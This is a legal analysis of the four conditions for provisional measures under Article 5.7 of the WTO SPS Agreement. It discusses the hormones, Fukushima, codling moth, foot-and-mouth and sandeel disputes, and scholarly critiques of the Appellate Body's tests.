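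The panel's reasoning was stronger on bioavailability, the share of a swallowed hormone that the body absorbs. Nobody had measured this in people for the synthetic hormones, but JECFA had assumed complete absorption, so new evidence could not have shown a higher figure. This reasoning seems right under any test, because a missing measurement does not prevent an assessment if the assessor can safely assume the worst case.

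The panel also relied on a remark by Dr. Guttenplan about trenbolone. He had said that nobody could yet set an accurate safe intake for it, but later explained that an assessment was still possible, only less accurate. That leaves open how inaccurate an assessment can be before it is no longer adequate, a question the Appellate Body did not address.

The panel found that none of the gaps was large enough to make the earlier evidence insufficient, so the ban failed the first condition and the panel did not examine the other three. It added that the EC could still restrict the five hormones if it completed risk assessments under Article 5.1.

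### How the United States and Canada defended the test

The EC argued on appeal that the threshold was far too high. In its view, the quality of new evidence mattered more than quantity, and a single study by respected scientists could be enough. It also said the test left no middle stage in which Article 5.7 could apply, because the evidence would pass straight from insufficient to sufficient.

The United States and Canada accepted that sufficient evidence can become insufficient, for instance if researchers discover a new route by which a product causes harm, or find harm at lower exposures than before. They also denied that "critical mass" meant a minimum number of studies. Canada said that even one new study could meet the test if it undermined the assumptions behind the current understanding.

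They wanted a high threshold because scientists had studied these hormones intensively for decades, and international standards for four of them had existed for more than 20 years. Canada thought a strict test was appropriate because the evidence had been good enough for those standards. It also argued that a government that trusts a respected minority of scientists can rely on them under Article 5.1, so it does not need Article 5.7.

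The panel had also defended its test, explaining that a critical mass could be less than the evidence needed for a new risk assessment, since Article 5.7 would otherwise be meaningless. A government might therefore have enough evidence to discredit the old assessment but not enough to write a new one. This answers Mercurio and Shao, who wonder why a government with a critical mass of new evidence would ever need a provisional measure.

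There is a good case for some strictness, because someone will eventually publish a study that raises doubts about almost any well-studied substance. If every such study were enough for a ban, a government could escape an unwelcome assessment by funding research until one turned up. That is a reason to examine new evidence carefully, but it does not show that the evidence must overturn the foundations of a field before a government may act on it provisionally.

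### What the Appellate Body put in its place

The Appellate Body reversed the panel in October 2008. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to a "paradigm shift." Small advances do not make earlier evidence insufficient, and neither does the mere possibility of more research, which always exists. But the Appellate Body read the panel's phrase about "fundamental precepts" as requiring governments to wait for a paradigm shift, and it thought this too inflexible because such shifts are rare.

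Under Article 5.7, a government may take a provisional measure if new evidence from a qualified and respected source "puts into question the relationship" between the existing evidence and the conclusions about risk. The new evidence does not have to replace the old. But if it is good enough to support a new and objective risk assessment, the government should carry one out and act under Article 5.1. Article 5.7 covers findings that undermine the old assessment but are not sufficient to support a new one.

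This seems to leave a gap while a government prepares its new assessment, because the evidence is sufficient but the assessment isn't finished. Lang noticed the gap before the appeal. He thinks it matters little in practice, because WTO disputes move so slowly that a few months of technical violation can go by without consequences.

The Appellate Body worded the new test in two ways. In paragraph 677, it described a respected view that leaves scientists unable to make a sufficiently objective assessment. In paragraph 725, it said that new developments need only "call into question" whether such an assessment is still possible. The second version is easier to meet, because a government can raise serious doubt about whether an assessment is possible without proving that it is impossible. Paragraph 725 deals directly with new findings, so it is probably the better guide for a case like this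 one.

Some minority views can meet either version, but the government must also consider evidence from all qualified and respected sources. Mercurio and Shao suggest borrowing a standard that the Appellate Body set out in the same report for Article 5.1. Under that standard, a minority view must be rigorous enough for the relevant field to regard it as legitimate science.

The Appellate Body used the evidence on children to show where the panel had gone wrong. Dr. Sippell had called the available data insufficient. Dr. De Brabander had said he could not call JECFA's data bad, but nobody would know whether they were good until someone checked them with modern methods. Even Dr. Boobis accepted that boys probably have less estradiol than scientists used to think, though not as little as Klein and colleagues had reported.

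The panel had dismissed the study partly because it dealt only with estradiol. The Appellate Body noted that the EC's committee had cited uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels as a reason for setting no safe threshold for any of the six hormones. It concluded that the panel should have asked whether the estradiol findings were relevant to the other five. The EC argued at the hearing that they were, at least for synthetic hormones with similar toxic effects, but the Appellate Body did not decide whether this was true.

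### International standards and the level of protection

The panel had relied heavily on the international standards. Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement presumes that a measure conforming to an international standard is lawful, and the panel inferred from this that the assessments behind the standards must have rested on sufficient evidence. It then used JECFA's work as a benchmark and asked whether the EC had done enough to displace it.

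The Appellate Body rejected that inference. The presumption protects governments that follow a standard, but it does not count against those that choose a higher level of protection. Article 5.7 lets governments base provisional measures on information from international organizations, among other sources. The drafters would probably not have allowed this if an international body's work on a risk always ruled out such measures.

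A complaining government can still submit international assessments, such as JECFA's, as evidence that an assessment is possible, and a panel can give them weight. But the government that imposed the measure can respond, and the panel has to judge each alleged gap separately. The legal test does not become stricter because a standard exists. However, the Appellate Body did not accept the EC's claim that the panel had made the standards impossible to rebut, noting that the panel had examined the EC's alleged gaps one by one.

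A similar dispute arose over the level of protection. The EC aimed for no avoidable risk from hormone residues and argued that evidence sufficient for the international standard might not be sufficient for this stricter aim. The panel replied that how much risk a government will accept does not affect whether a risk exists or how large it is, and concluded that a panel must judge the sufficiency of the evidence separately from the level of protection. The *EC – Biotech* panel had taken much the same view.

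The level of protection a government chooses can change the questions it needs to ask. Suppose an international body accepts small residues and has studied only the doses around its limit. A country that wants to avoid even smaller exposures may need to know how doses far below that limit affect young children, and perhaps nobody has studied this. At the hearing, the United States and Canada both conceded that the level of protection can affect the scope and methods of a risk assessment.

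The Appellate Body took this middle position. A stricter government may frame its assessment differently and may need research that the international body did not do. But whether the evidence is sufficient remains a "rigorous and objective" question that the government's aim does not settle in advance. The EC therefore had to identify something it needed to know that the existing research did not show, rather than simply announce that it wanted zero risk.

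### What happened to the hormone ban

The Appellate Body reversed the finding that the ban failed Article 5.7, but it did not decide whether the ban was lawful. The panel had made too many mistakes, and the parties disagreed too much about the facts, for it to complete the analysis. It also found that the panel had treated the EC unfairly by consulting Dr. Boisseau and Dr. Boobis. Both had worked with JECFA, whose assessments the EC was disputing, and the Appellate Body found that these ties compromised the panel's independence.

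The 1998 rulings against the EC therefore stayed in force. The Appellate Body recommended that the parties begin new proceedings without delay to settle whether the EC now complied. Its report leaves open whether the evidence on any of the five hormones was insufficient, and whether the ban would have met the other three conditions.

### Does the ruling answer Lang's criticisms?

Lang, writing after the panel's report but before the appeal, identified two difficulties in the case law. One was that Article 5.7 seemed to stop applying once someone had done a risk assessment. The Appellate Body's 2008 ruling largely solves this for new evidence about a known danger. Lang had proposed that such evidence should be enough if it gave a regulator good reason to doubt the reliability of the old evidence, and the ruling adopted a very similar test.

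He also wanted Article 5.7 to cover new dangers. An assessment might have examined whether a modified crop is toxic but not its long-term effects on wildlife. The Appellate Body did not discuss new dangers separately, but its instruction to judge each gap on its own terms seems to cover them. Greece would have had a better argument after 2008, because a panel would have had to ask whether the original assessment dealt with people who eat wild plants before treating it as sufficient.

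The outcome is less clear when critics expose weaknesses in the existing assessment without presenting new evidence or a new danger. Austria had complained, for instance, that nobody had examined one type of maize under realistic conditions. The 2008 panel's test required new evidence or information, and Lang thinks pointing out flaws in the old research would not have met it. The Appellate Body usually spoke of new evidence as well, but in paragraph 677 it referred only to a qualified and respected scientific "view". A careful critique of old studies should therefore be enough if it shows that they cannot support an objective assessment.

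Lang found another possible route for such critics under Article 5.1. The *EC – Biotech* panel implied that a government might base a ban on an assessment that had found no risk, if it identified the assessment's uncertainties and explained why they justified the ban. The panel said none of the nine bans came with such an explanation. Lang thinks this was too strict, because several of the governments had made detailed and reasoned criticisms.

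The ruling does not help a government that believes no amount of research would let a risk assessment predict certain harms. Austria had argued that some risks of genetically modified maize were incalculable in principle. The Appellate Body regards insufficiency as a temporary state that ends when the government obtains the missing evidence, so it does not include a permanent limit on what science can predict.

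Lang's other difficulty arises when a government has good grounds for a provisional measure but then neglects the research or the review. Because the four conditions are cumulative, the measure itself becomes unlawful, even if the danger looks as serious as it did at the start. Lang would treat the neglect as a separate breach, so the government would have to do the research but could keep the restriction in the meantime.

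He points out that the drafters put these duties in a separate sentence instead of writing that a Member may adopt a measure "provided that" it does research. He also sees a logical flaw in the current approach, because a government that neglects research would fall under Article 5.1 instead of Article 5.7 and have to base its measure on a risk assessment, although the evidence for one does not exist.

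The United States had objected to a similar argument in 1999, saying that it would let governments keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang answers that governments would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient and that they had acted on pertinent information. This is not fully convincing, because a government that does no research helps to keep the evidence insufficient. Lang's better answer is that the WTO should supervise the research more closely, though he admits that it might have to experiment with its procedures.

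Nobody asked the Appellate Body to decide this in 2008, but it again called research and review "conditions for maintaining" a measure, which counts against Lang's reading. Mercurio and Shao support Lang and see a hint of his reading in a passage where the Appellate Body said it would judge a government's research and review during an emergency in light of that emergency. They concede that the hint is not altogether clear. The passage seems to be about how much effort to expect from the government, not what happens to the measure if that effort falls short.

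The ruling may still remove the logical flaw, because it makes the choice between Article 5.1 and Article 5.7 depend on the state of the evidence. A government that neglects its research while the evidence is still insufficient would breach Article 5.7 itself, and would not have to produce a risk assessment that the evidence cannot support. It remains unsettled whether that government would have to lift the restriction or could keep it and start the research late.

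## Condition two: the measure rests on available pertinent information

A government that meets the first condition lacks enough evidence for a risk assessment. To meet the second, it must still have some relevant information when it acts, and its measure must follow from that information. Panels have said far less about this condition than about the first. When Mercurio and Shao surveyed the disputes in 2010, they found that nobody had yet explored what "pertinent information" means.

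### A sign of risk and a measure that fits it

The WTO Appellate Body set the standard in paragraph 678 of its 2008 report on the second hormones dispute. A government needs "some evidentiary basis indicating the possible existence of a risk", and there must be "a rational and objective relationship" between this information and the measure.

Article 5.7 covers cases where there is some sign of a risk but, under condition one, too little scientific evidence for an adequate risk assessment. The Appellate Body called it a "safety valve" for these cases, a phrase it took from Canada's written argument.

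In paragraph 681, the Appellate Body said that sometimes no pertinent scientific information indicates a risk, and then even a provisional measure is unwarranted. Suppose a company invents a food additive that nobody has studied. The evidence is plainly insufficient, but a government that wants to ban the additive still needs some information that points to harm, perhaps its chemical resemblance to a known toxin.

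The required relationship limits which measure the government can choose. In the earlier hypothetical, a fruit might carry a mold that kills trees. If trees have died near several places that handle fruit from one valley, the government has some reason to restrict fruit from that valley. It is harder to see how those deaths would support a ban on fruit from another continent, or on juice that the producer has boiled.

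### What counts as information

The two sources that Article 5.7 names, international organizations and other Members' SPS measures, are only examples, as the word "including" shows.

A WTO panel applied the condition in *Korea* (2018), a dispute over South Korea's restrictions on Japanese food after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Korea at first required extra tests for radioactivity and banned a few products, such as Pacific cod from five prefectures. In September 2013, after news of leaks from the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the tests to more foods. The Appellate Body later set aside the panel's findings on Article 5.7, so they have no legal force, but they are still a useful example of how a panel might reason.

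Korea's early measures met the second condition because Korea had used both sources of information named in Article 5.7. It had closely copied Japan's restrictions on Japanese food, and it used limits from the Codex Alimentarius Commission for radioactive substances other than caesium. Japan had adopted its first restrictions in an emergency, without a risk assessment, so a government can copy a measure even if the country that designed it had not assessed the risk either.

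Relying on other countries' measures could become circular if a dozen governments banned a product and each cited the other eleven. A country's measure should probably count only to the extent that it knew something about the risk. Japan's restrictions were good evidence because Japan had the best access to the facts and no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own fish.

Expert opinion can also count as pertinent information, including a respected view that the existing studies cannot support an objective assessment. But under paragraph 678, someone must probably also have identified a possible harm. For example, a toxicologist might show that all the old studies of a residue are worthless, so nobody knows whether it is safe. The government would still need some reason to suspect that the residue is harmful, which could come from a different scientist.

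Mercurio and Shao ask whether pertinent information includes opinions that other scientists have not reviewed, or that do not fully fit existing theory. They quote the legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski, who places pertinent information somewhere between no information and scientific data, which leaves the question largely open. Unreviewed findings should count in at least some cases, since the first reports of a new hazard often appear before anyone has had time to review them. It is less clear that an opinion should count if it conflicts with accepted theory, but the Appellate Body's acceptance of respected minority views suggests that a panel should not reject an opinion for that conflict alone.

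They also ask about surveys of public attitudes, a question the Korea panel answered. When Korea announced its 2013 measures, it cited growing public concern about contaminated water flowing into the sea, uncertainty about how the situation would develop, and the difficulty of making predictions from Japan's data. The panel held that none of these was pertinent information, because Article 5.7 is about basing measures on science.

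During the dispute Korea offered much better material, including estimates of the radioactive releases and data on contamination in Japanese fish. The panel replied that listing documents is not enough and that a government must show it based its measure on the information. A question-and-answer document that Korea had published with the 2013 measures mentioned none of this material except the Codex standard. That standard sets levels below which countries can safely trade food, so it did not help to justify a ban. Korea also failed to explain how the Codex limits supported its rule requiring further tests on food with more than 0.5 becquerels of caesium or iodine per kilogram.

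The panel was a little harsh here. Korea's announcement did refer to contaminated water reaching the sea, and caesium readings in groundwater at the plant had risen more than tenfold in five days that summer. That is information about a hazard, even if Korea presented it as a matter of public concern. But it only weakly supported a ban on all fish from eight prefectures, because the panel's experts said the best way to find out what is in food is to test it. A government can avoid part of Korea's problem by recording, when it acts, what it knows and why this supports the restriction.

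### When a risk is merely hypothetical

Neither the Appellate Body nor the Korea panel said how strong the sign of a risk must be. The word "possible" in paragraph 678 sets a low threshold, so evidence that a pest might enter can be enough under Article 5.7 even though it is too weak for a risk assessment.

Still, the Fukushima dispute suggests that a theoretical possibility of harm is not enough. Korea argued that nobody could rule out another accident at the damaged plant. The panel answered that an accident could happen at any nuclear plant at any time, and that Article 5.7 was not meant for this kind of "inherent and permanent uncertainty". If a new accident occurred, Korea could respond to it then.

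The panel said this about the first condition, but it is also useful to ask under the second whether the information distinguishes the product from others that the government leaves alone. A known leak at one plant does this, unlike the general possibility of accidents. Korea might have replied that a wrecked plant is more likely to leak than an intact one. That seems true, but Korea would still have needed to show how a further leak might make the food unsafe.

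In paragraph 680 of its 2008 report, the Appellate Body accepted that a government facing an emergency will act "on the basis of limited information". It also repeated that responsible governments tend to be cautious where harm could be irreversible. A panel might therefore accept weaker evidence of a deadly risk than of a mild one, although the Appellate Body did not say how much weaker.

### Whether the measure must also be mild and even-handed

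A government with pertinent information could still choose a measure much harsher than necessary. Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than the Member's level of protection requires. To prove a breach, the complaining government must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves that level and is significantly less restrictive of trade.

Two other provisions deal with unequal treatment. Article 2.3 prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail. Article 5.5 requires a Member to avoid arbitrary differences in the level of protection it demands in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A government might breach Article 5.5 by demanding near-zero risk from an imported fruit while tolerating a much larger risk of the same kind from a domestic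 fruit.

The text suggests that Articles 2.3, 5.5 and 5.6 all apply to provisional measures. Article 2.2 contains an exception for Article 5.7, but these three articles contain no similar exception. The drafters included a special reference in Article 5.6 to measures that conform to international standards, so they could easily have added one for provisional measures.

The WTO panel in the Fukushima dispute recorded disagreement among governments about how the SPS Agreement's other obligations apply to provisional measures. Japan said Article 5.7 offers no exemption from Articles 2.3 and 5.6. Canada cited *EC – Biotech* for the view that Article 2.3 covers provisional measures, and said the agreement does not create "parallel universes" with separate obligations for provisional and definitive measures. Korea wanted the panel to judge every claim in light of the provisional nature of its measures.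 The European Union suggested a different standard for discrimination by provisional measures, even where a measure did not meet all four conditions. The panel left the matter open because it had found none of Korea's measures qualified under Article 5.7.

The panel did reject Korea's related argument that a panel should consider only the information Korean regulators had at the time. It said a government could then evade Article 5.6 by never completing a risk assessment. This reasoning supports Japan and Canada, since a full exemption for provisional measures would create much the same incentive.

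Even if Article 5.6 applies, a complaining government will find it hard to prove a breach while there is little evidence. Suppose an exporting country proposes washing the fruit instead of banning it. If nobody knows whether the mold lives on the skin or inside the flesh, the exporter cannot show that washing would protect the importing country as well as a ban would. Japan accepted that a lack of evidence can matter in this way. But if research later finds the mold only on the skin, the ban may become more restrictive than necessary, even though the risk is real.

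Article 2.2 also requires that a Member apply a measure only to the extent necessary to protect health. Mercurio and Shao note that the exception for Article 5.7 could be read to lift both this requirement and the requirement of sufficient evidence, or only the latter. The Appellate Body's 2008 statement that Article 2.2 "excludes from its scope" situations of insufficient evidence favors the first reading. Mercurio and Shao doubt that a panel would accept an unnecessary measure under either reading. The question matters less if Article 5.6 applies, because that article has its own limit on excessive measures.

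### A fishing ban with good science behind it

A 2025 dispute between the European Union and the United Kingdom shows that a measure can rest on adequate science and still be unlawful. It concerned sandeels, small fish that many seabirds eat. On 26 March 2024, the UK and Scottish governments banned sandeel fishing in the English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters. Harrison notes in *Regulatory Autonomy in Post-Brexit Waters* that the EU held more than 95% of that year's North Sea catch limit of 169,411 tonnes.

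The EU brought the case under its trade agreement with the UK, not under WTO law. That agreement requires each side to base fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to have regard to the principle of applying proportionate and non-discriminatory measures.

The duty to use the best advice is stricter than condition two, but the test for "based on" is similar. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), a measure need not conform to the advice, but there must be "a rational or objective relationship" between them. The Appellate Body used the same words about Article 2.2 in 1999. Both sides had accepted this test, and the tribunal did not cite SPS case law for it, although the EU had filed the 2008 hormones report as an exhibit. To decide what makes advice scientific, the tribunal relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, the trade agreement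 and a UN code of conduct for fisheries.

The tribunal also interpreted the word "available", which Article 5.7 shares. The UK initially argued that the word covered only advice that existed when the government made its decision, but the tribunal read it to include advice that the government could reasonably have obtained by then. If a WTO panel adopted this reading, a government could not ignore an existing study that it could easily have requested from another country.

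The EU's main scientific objection was to the computer model behind the English ban. The model predicted that closing UK waters would increase the total seabird mass by about 6 to 8%. The EU argued, among other things, that the model did not account for where the birds feed and how far this overlaps with the fishing grounds. The tribunal concluded that the alleged flaws would not have materially changed the results, so it dismissed the scientific claim for both the English and the Scottish waters.

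The English ban failed on proportionality. The UK had promised EU boats access to its waters for a transition period, and Harrison explains that the record of the English decision contained no explicit consideration of this right. The Scottish government had taken the effect on EU access into account, so its ban survived. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025) records that the three arbitrators were unanimous. They also rejected the claim of discrimination.

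Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement would have posed a different problem for the UK. The duty to "have regard to" proportionality concerns how a government reaches its decision, and the UK government said it might be able to comply without lifting the ban. Under Article 5.6, a panel examines the measure itself. If a significantly milder measure would give the same protection, a government cannot defend its ban by showing that it considered everyone's interests carefully.

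## Conditions three and four: seeking more information and reviewing the measure in time

The third and fourth conditions apply as long as a provisional measure stays in force. The leading ruling on both is *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, which concerned Japan's rules against the codling moth.

### The codling moth and the rule about varieties

Codling moths lay their eggs on leaves, nuts or fruit, and the larvae burrow into the nuts or fruit to feed. In the United States they attack apples and walnuts, and sometimes nectarines and cherries. They live throughout the temperate zone, but nobody had found them in Japan. The United States agreed that Japan had good reason to keep them out.

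In 1950 Japan banned imports of eight crops that can carry the moth: apples, cherries, peaches (including nectarines), walnuts, apricots, pears, plums and quinces. As with fire blight, an exporting country could have the ban lifted by proving that another safeguard worked equally well. In practice that safeguard was fumigation with methyl bromide, a poisonous gas, in a closed chamber. The gas kills the larvae, and apples also went through cold storage, which kills the eggs.

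The 1998 WTO panel report describes how an exporter got Japan to approve its first variety of a fruit. Researchers had to find out which life stage of the moth was hardest to kill and estimate a dose of gas that would kill all the insects. They then tested the treatment on 30,000 insects, and Japan accepted it only if none survived. Finally, they repeated the test on 10,000 insects with Japanese experts present. The United States did not object to any of these steps.

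It objected to the tests required for additional varieties. Approval of one variety of nectarine did not cover any other, so for each new one the exporter had to run small tests at several doses and compare the results with those for an approved variety. The exporter then had to run another test on 10,000 insects, using one representative variety from the group it wanted approved. If the gas worked significantly less well on a new variety, the exporter had to develop a new treatment and test it on a large scale.

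The United States said this took at least two to four years for each variety. By then it had tested ten varieties of nectarines, nine of cherries, seven of apples and four of walnuts. In every case, the treatment that worked on one variety of a product had also worked on the others.

### What the test data showed

Japan was concerned about sorption, the process by which fruit soaks up some of the gas. If one variety soaks up more than another, perhaps because it is oilier or has a rougher surface, less gas stays in the chamber's air and more moths might survive.

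Japan relied on six studies, which used two measurements. Three compared CxT values, meaning the concentration of gas multiplied by the time the insects spend in it. The concentration falls during fumigation, so researchers use an average. For example, an average of 34 grams per cubic meter over two hours gives a CxT value of 68, the value that had proved effective for nectarines. If two chambers receive the same amount of gas and one ends up with a lower CxT value, its contents absorbed more of the gas or more of it escaped.

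The other three studies compared LD50 values, the doses that kill half the insects. A lower LD50 means the insects die more easily. In a 1987 study of six American nectarine varieties, the LD50 was lower for Summer Grand than for the others.

The three experts the panel consulted, Dr. Ducom, Dr. Heather and Mr. Taylor, accepted that the results differed between samples and that variety might, in theory, matter. But they doubted that the studies supported Japan's rule.

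One problem was the use of LD50 values, the doses that kill half the insects. A quarantine treatment has to kill nearly every insect, and an LD50 is a poor guide to the dose needed for that. The experts also thought that some of the differences were too small to matter biologically, even when statistically significant.

More importantly, nobody had shown that variety caused the differences. A leaky chamber, a fuller load or riper fruit could have had the same effect. In one study, some of the apples had been stored for one month and others for three, so the researchers could not tell whether variety or storage time explained the results. Researchers also normally added 10 to 20% to the dose as a safety margin. Dr. Heather and Mr. Taylor thought this would probably cover any difference between varieties, but Japan replied that storage bins and warehouse walls could absorb more gas than the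 margin allowed for.

Dr. Ducom said that the American position, which extended the results to every untested variety, was also closer to intuition than to science. He regretted that nobody had set up a research program to settle the question.

Such research would have been fairly easy. According to Dr. Ducom, a researcher could put the fruit in the chamber without insects and measure how much gas stayed in the air. Fumigation took two hours and the result was available immediately.

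The panel found that Japan lacked sufficient scientific evidence for its rule on apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts, so Japan had to rely on Article 5.7.

### The information has to bear on the risk

Japan said it was already seeking information. Exporters sent it new data whenever they asked for approval of another variety, and its agriculture ministry ran studies at a research station in Yokohama. On appeal, Japan described this as learning from experience, because each variety it successfully imported added to its knowledge.

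Paragraph 92 of the WTO appeal report confirms that Article 5.7 does not prescribe a research method or require results. Japan, and the European Communities as a third party, had argued on this basis that the panel was wrong to require specific information.

The Appellate Body inferred from the purpose of the duty to seek more information that the information must be "germane" to the risk assessment the government could not yet make. For a pest, that assessment includes comparing the risk under different measures.

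Japan's data did not do this. The exporters had designed their studies to comply with the rule, so they tested whether a treatment worked on a particular variety. None of the studies tested the assumption behind the rule, that differences between varieties change how well the treatment works. Japan's 1996 risk assessment dealt with the codling moth, but it also did not mention testing by variety or any other measure that might reduce the risk.

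The panel said the same about two studies from the Yokohama station, which seems a little harsh for one of them. That study measured how much gas 13 varieties of apples and three of nectarines absorbed, which is close to what the experts recommended. But its apples had been stored for different lengths of time, so it could not isolate the effect of variety. Japan could have repeated it with apples stored for the same length of time.

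Japan's arguments were also hard to reconcile. When it defended the rule under Article 2.2, it said that a successful treatment proved only that the treatment worked on the varieties tested, not that varieties were alike. When it invoked Article 5.7, it said that it would eventually be able to use these same successes to determine whether it could extend the treatment to other varieties. If the first argument was right, no number of successful imports could have shown whether the treatment would work on other varieties.

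The panel did accept that a government can learn from experience. If 30 varieties are tested and all pass, that is some evidence that the next one will pass too. Dr. Heather reasoned similarly when he said that the consistent success of the large-scale tests suggested there were no differences big enough to matter. A government could formalize this reasoning by deciding in advance how many successes would be enough to drop the rule. Otherwise it can keep collecting data indefinitely without getting closer to a decision.

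"Germane" is still a fairly low standard. The research must be relevant, but a panel would not need to decide whether the government chose the best study or spent enough money. Japan failed to meet it because its information did not address the central question at all.

### How long is a reasonable period?

The panel thought that Japan had had plenty of time to investigate whether differences between varieties mattered. Japan had been lifting import bans one variety at a time since 1969, when it admitted the Solo variety of Hawaiian papaya, and had done so for the American products in the dispute since 1978.

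Japan replied that the duty to review did not exist before the SPS Agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, so the period for review could not have begun earlier. The European Communities agreed and thought that applying such a measure for four years was not unreasonable.

The Appellate Body accepted that the duty dated only from 1995 but still ruled against Japan. It named two factors in paragraph 93, the difficulty of obtaining the information and the characteristics of the measure. The first counted against Japan because the panel had found that the information would be relatively easy to collect. Short fumigation tests could provide it, so Japan could not reasonably wait for years.

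The Appellate Body did not say exactly how long Japan had been under the duty. The WTO set up the panel in November 1997, a little under three years after the duty began, and the panel reported in October 1998. In a later dispute, Argentina argued that the Appellate Body had treated less than three years as a reasonable period. This seems to be a misreading, because the ruling contains no such figure and Japan lost.

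The Appellate Body did not explain how the characteristics of the measure affect the period. A government should probably review a complete ban sooner than an extra inspection, since exporters lose much more for each month of delay. The European Communities had also suggested considering the risk. That could support a longer period where a mistake would be disastrous, though it also gives the government a stronger reason to start its research quickly.

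The United States also argued that Japan could not carry out a proper review because it had not looked for relevant information. This seems right, since the review has to draw on new information.

### A government should know what is missing

The WTO's 2008 appeal report on the European hormone ban made the duty to seek information more concrete. Under paragraph 679, a government that adopts a provisional measure should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it intends to take to fill them. It must make its best efforts to fill those gaps, through its own research or by gathering information from international organizations and other sources.

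A government does not have to guarantee results or predict what it will find. If it commissions a sound study, it has therefore done what Article 5.7 requires, even if the study is inconclusive. A small country without suitable laboratories should also be able to comply by asking other governments for data that would help it assess the risk.

By this standard, Japan should have said that it did not know whether varieties absorb different amounts of gas and that it planned to run sorption tests to find out. A plan like this helps the government as well as exporters. If a complaint comes later, the government can show which question it set out to answer and what it did to answer it, instead of searching old files for research that looks relevant.

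Paragraph 680 contains the allowance for emergencies. Suppose an unknown disease is killing cattle. For the first few weeks, the government's veterinarians may be too busy containing outbreaks to run careful experiments, and a panel should not hold this against them. But the allowance presumably shrinks as the emergency passes. Two years later, with the outbreaks under control, the government would find it hard to excuse a lack of research by saying its veterinarians were busy at the start.

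### Argentine beef and European pigs

*US – Animals* (2015) concerned foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads easily among cattle, pigs and other animals. In 2001, after outbreaks in Argentina, the United States stopped allowing imports of fresh Argentine beef. It also kept out animals and meat from Patagonia, in the south of the country. In November 2002, Argentina applied to resume its beef exports. In 2003, it asked the United States to recognize southern Patagonia as free of the disease, and in 2008 it added another part of the region to that request. The United States had still not decided on these requests when the WTO set up a panel on 28 January 2013.

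The United States argued that Argentina's applications had turned the existing ban into a provisional measure. A government that receives such an application usually does not yet know whether the exporter is free of disease. If it could not keep its ban while it found out, it would have to open its market as soon as an exporter claimed to be disease-free. Argentina replied that the United States had not provisionally adopted anything, since nothing had changed except that Argentina had applied.

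The panel left this question "for another day and another case" because it could decide the dispute on the other two conditions. According to the WTO panel report, when the panel asked the United States what information was missing, the United States could point only to information that had gone out of date through its own inaction. The US animal health agency had visited northern Argentina in September 2006 and Patagonia in February 2009. After each visit, it did not seek further information about that region until the panel was established.

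The United States also relied on Article 6.3 of the SPS Agreement, which requires an exporting country to demonstrate that an area is free of disease. The panel accepted that both sides have to cooperate, but it held that an exporter's application does not relieve the importing government of its duty to identify the gaps in the evidence and tell the exporter what they are. This makes sense, because an exporter needs to know what evidence is missing before it can provide it.

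In applying the duty to review, the panel looked mainly at the reasons for the delay, not its length. It borrowed this approach from Annex C of the SPS Agreement, which requires governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". It also noted that arbitrators who set deadlines for complying with WTO rulings take a reasonable period to mean the shortest one possible under the country's legal system. These deadlines do not apply to Article 5.7, but the panel took them to suggest that governments should act as quickly as they legally can unless they have a good reason for delay.

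The United States said that Argentina had been slow to answer questions and had deliberately concealed the full extent of the outbreaks of 2000 to 2002. There were also new outbreaks in 2003 and 2006. But none of this explained why the review of northern Argentina's application made so little progress between September 2006 and January 2013. The panel found that the United States had met neither duty.

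Its approach works well when a regulator has stopped working on a file. It will be harder to apply when the regulator is waiting for science. A regulator controls when it sends a questionnaire but not when a long experiment will produce results, so a panel would also need to ask whether the regulator started the experiment promptly and whether a faster one was available.

The panel also cited *EC – Biotech* for the point that a government may not put off its review merely because the new information would not show precisely enough whether a different measure would give it the protection it wants. The government has to review the measure with the information it has, even if it then decides to keep the measure.

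The European Union, a third party in *US – Animals*, distinguished gaps in science from gaps in knowledge about a particular country. Scientists understood foot-and-mouth disease well, but the dispute was about conditions in Argentina. The European Union suggested that governments should normally be able to fill gaps about a country sooner than gaps in science.

The EU had a dispute with Russia over a similar problem. According to the European Commission's page on the case, *WT/DS475*, four wild boar in Lithuania and Poland were found to have African swine fever in January 2014, and Russia responded by banning pigs and pork. *Russian Federation* (2017), an article on the dispute, explains that the EU challenged both a ban on products from the entire EU and separate bans on those from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, where the disease had appeared.

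A government that wants to treat such a ban as provisional would have to say what it still needs to know. If the question is whether the disease has reached farms in Spain, the government can ask for Spanish test records and send inspectors. That should take much less time than finding out whether a hormone causes cancer, so the government should review the ban sooner. It may also need to review the ban region by region, because it could learn that one area is free of the disease while still being unsure about another.

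### When honest research does not settle the question

Japan and the United States both lost because they had done too little. It is harder to say whether a government can renew a restriction when it has done everything Article 5.7 requires and the evidence is still inconclusive. In the earlier example, a government restricts fruit that might carry a tree-killing mold. It could identify the gaps in the evidence, pay for good studies and review the restriction on time, and scientists might still be unable to say after ten years whether the fruit spreads the mold.

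The text of Article 5.7 suggests that it can. The government must review the measure but does not have to repeal it. The article sets no final date, although other WTO rules include one where a limit was intended. The Agreement on Safeguards, for example, limits provisional safeguard measures to 200 days. The first condition can also be met for a long time, since the Appellate Body accepted in *Japan – Apples* that evidence may be insufficient even after extensive research.

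Mercurio and Shao's reading of Article 5.7 also supports renewal. If a restriction can remain in place when a government neglects research, as they and Lang believe, it should certainly remain when honest research produces no answer. The European Union took a similar view in *US – Animals*, saying that a provisional measure could last for many years or even indefinitely.

The opposing view is based on the word "provisionally". China, another third party in that dispute, said that a provisional measure must be temporary, and suggested that the panel look at what the United States did after adopting its ban. Argentina warned that, under the American interpretation, a government could keep a provisional measure forever by saying that its review was still under way. The United States had itself raised this concern in the codling moth dispute, where it said that calling Japan's 50-year-old measure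 provisional strained credulity.

The Appellate Body has not decided between these views. It has said that the two duties highlight the provisional nature of the measure, which slightly supports the view that a measure cannot be renewed endlessly. But "provisional" could mean either that the measure must eventually end or only that the government must keep reconsidering it.

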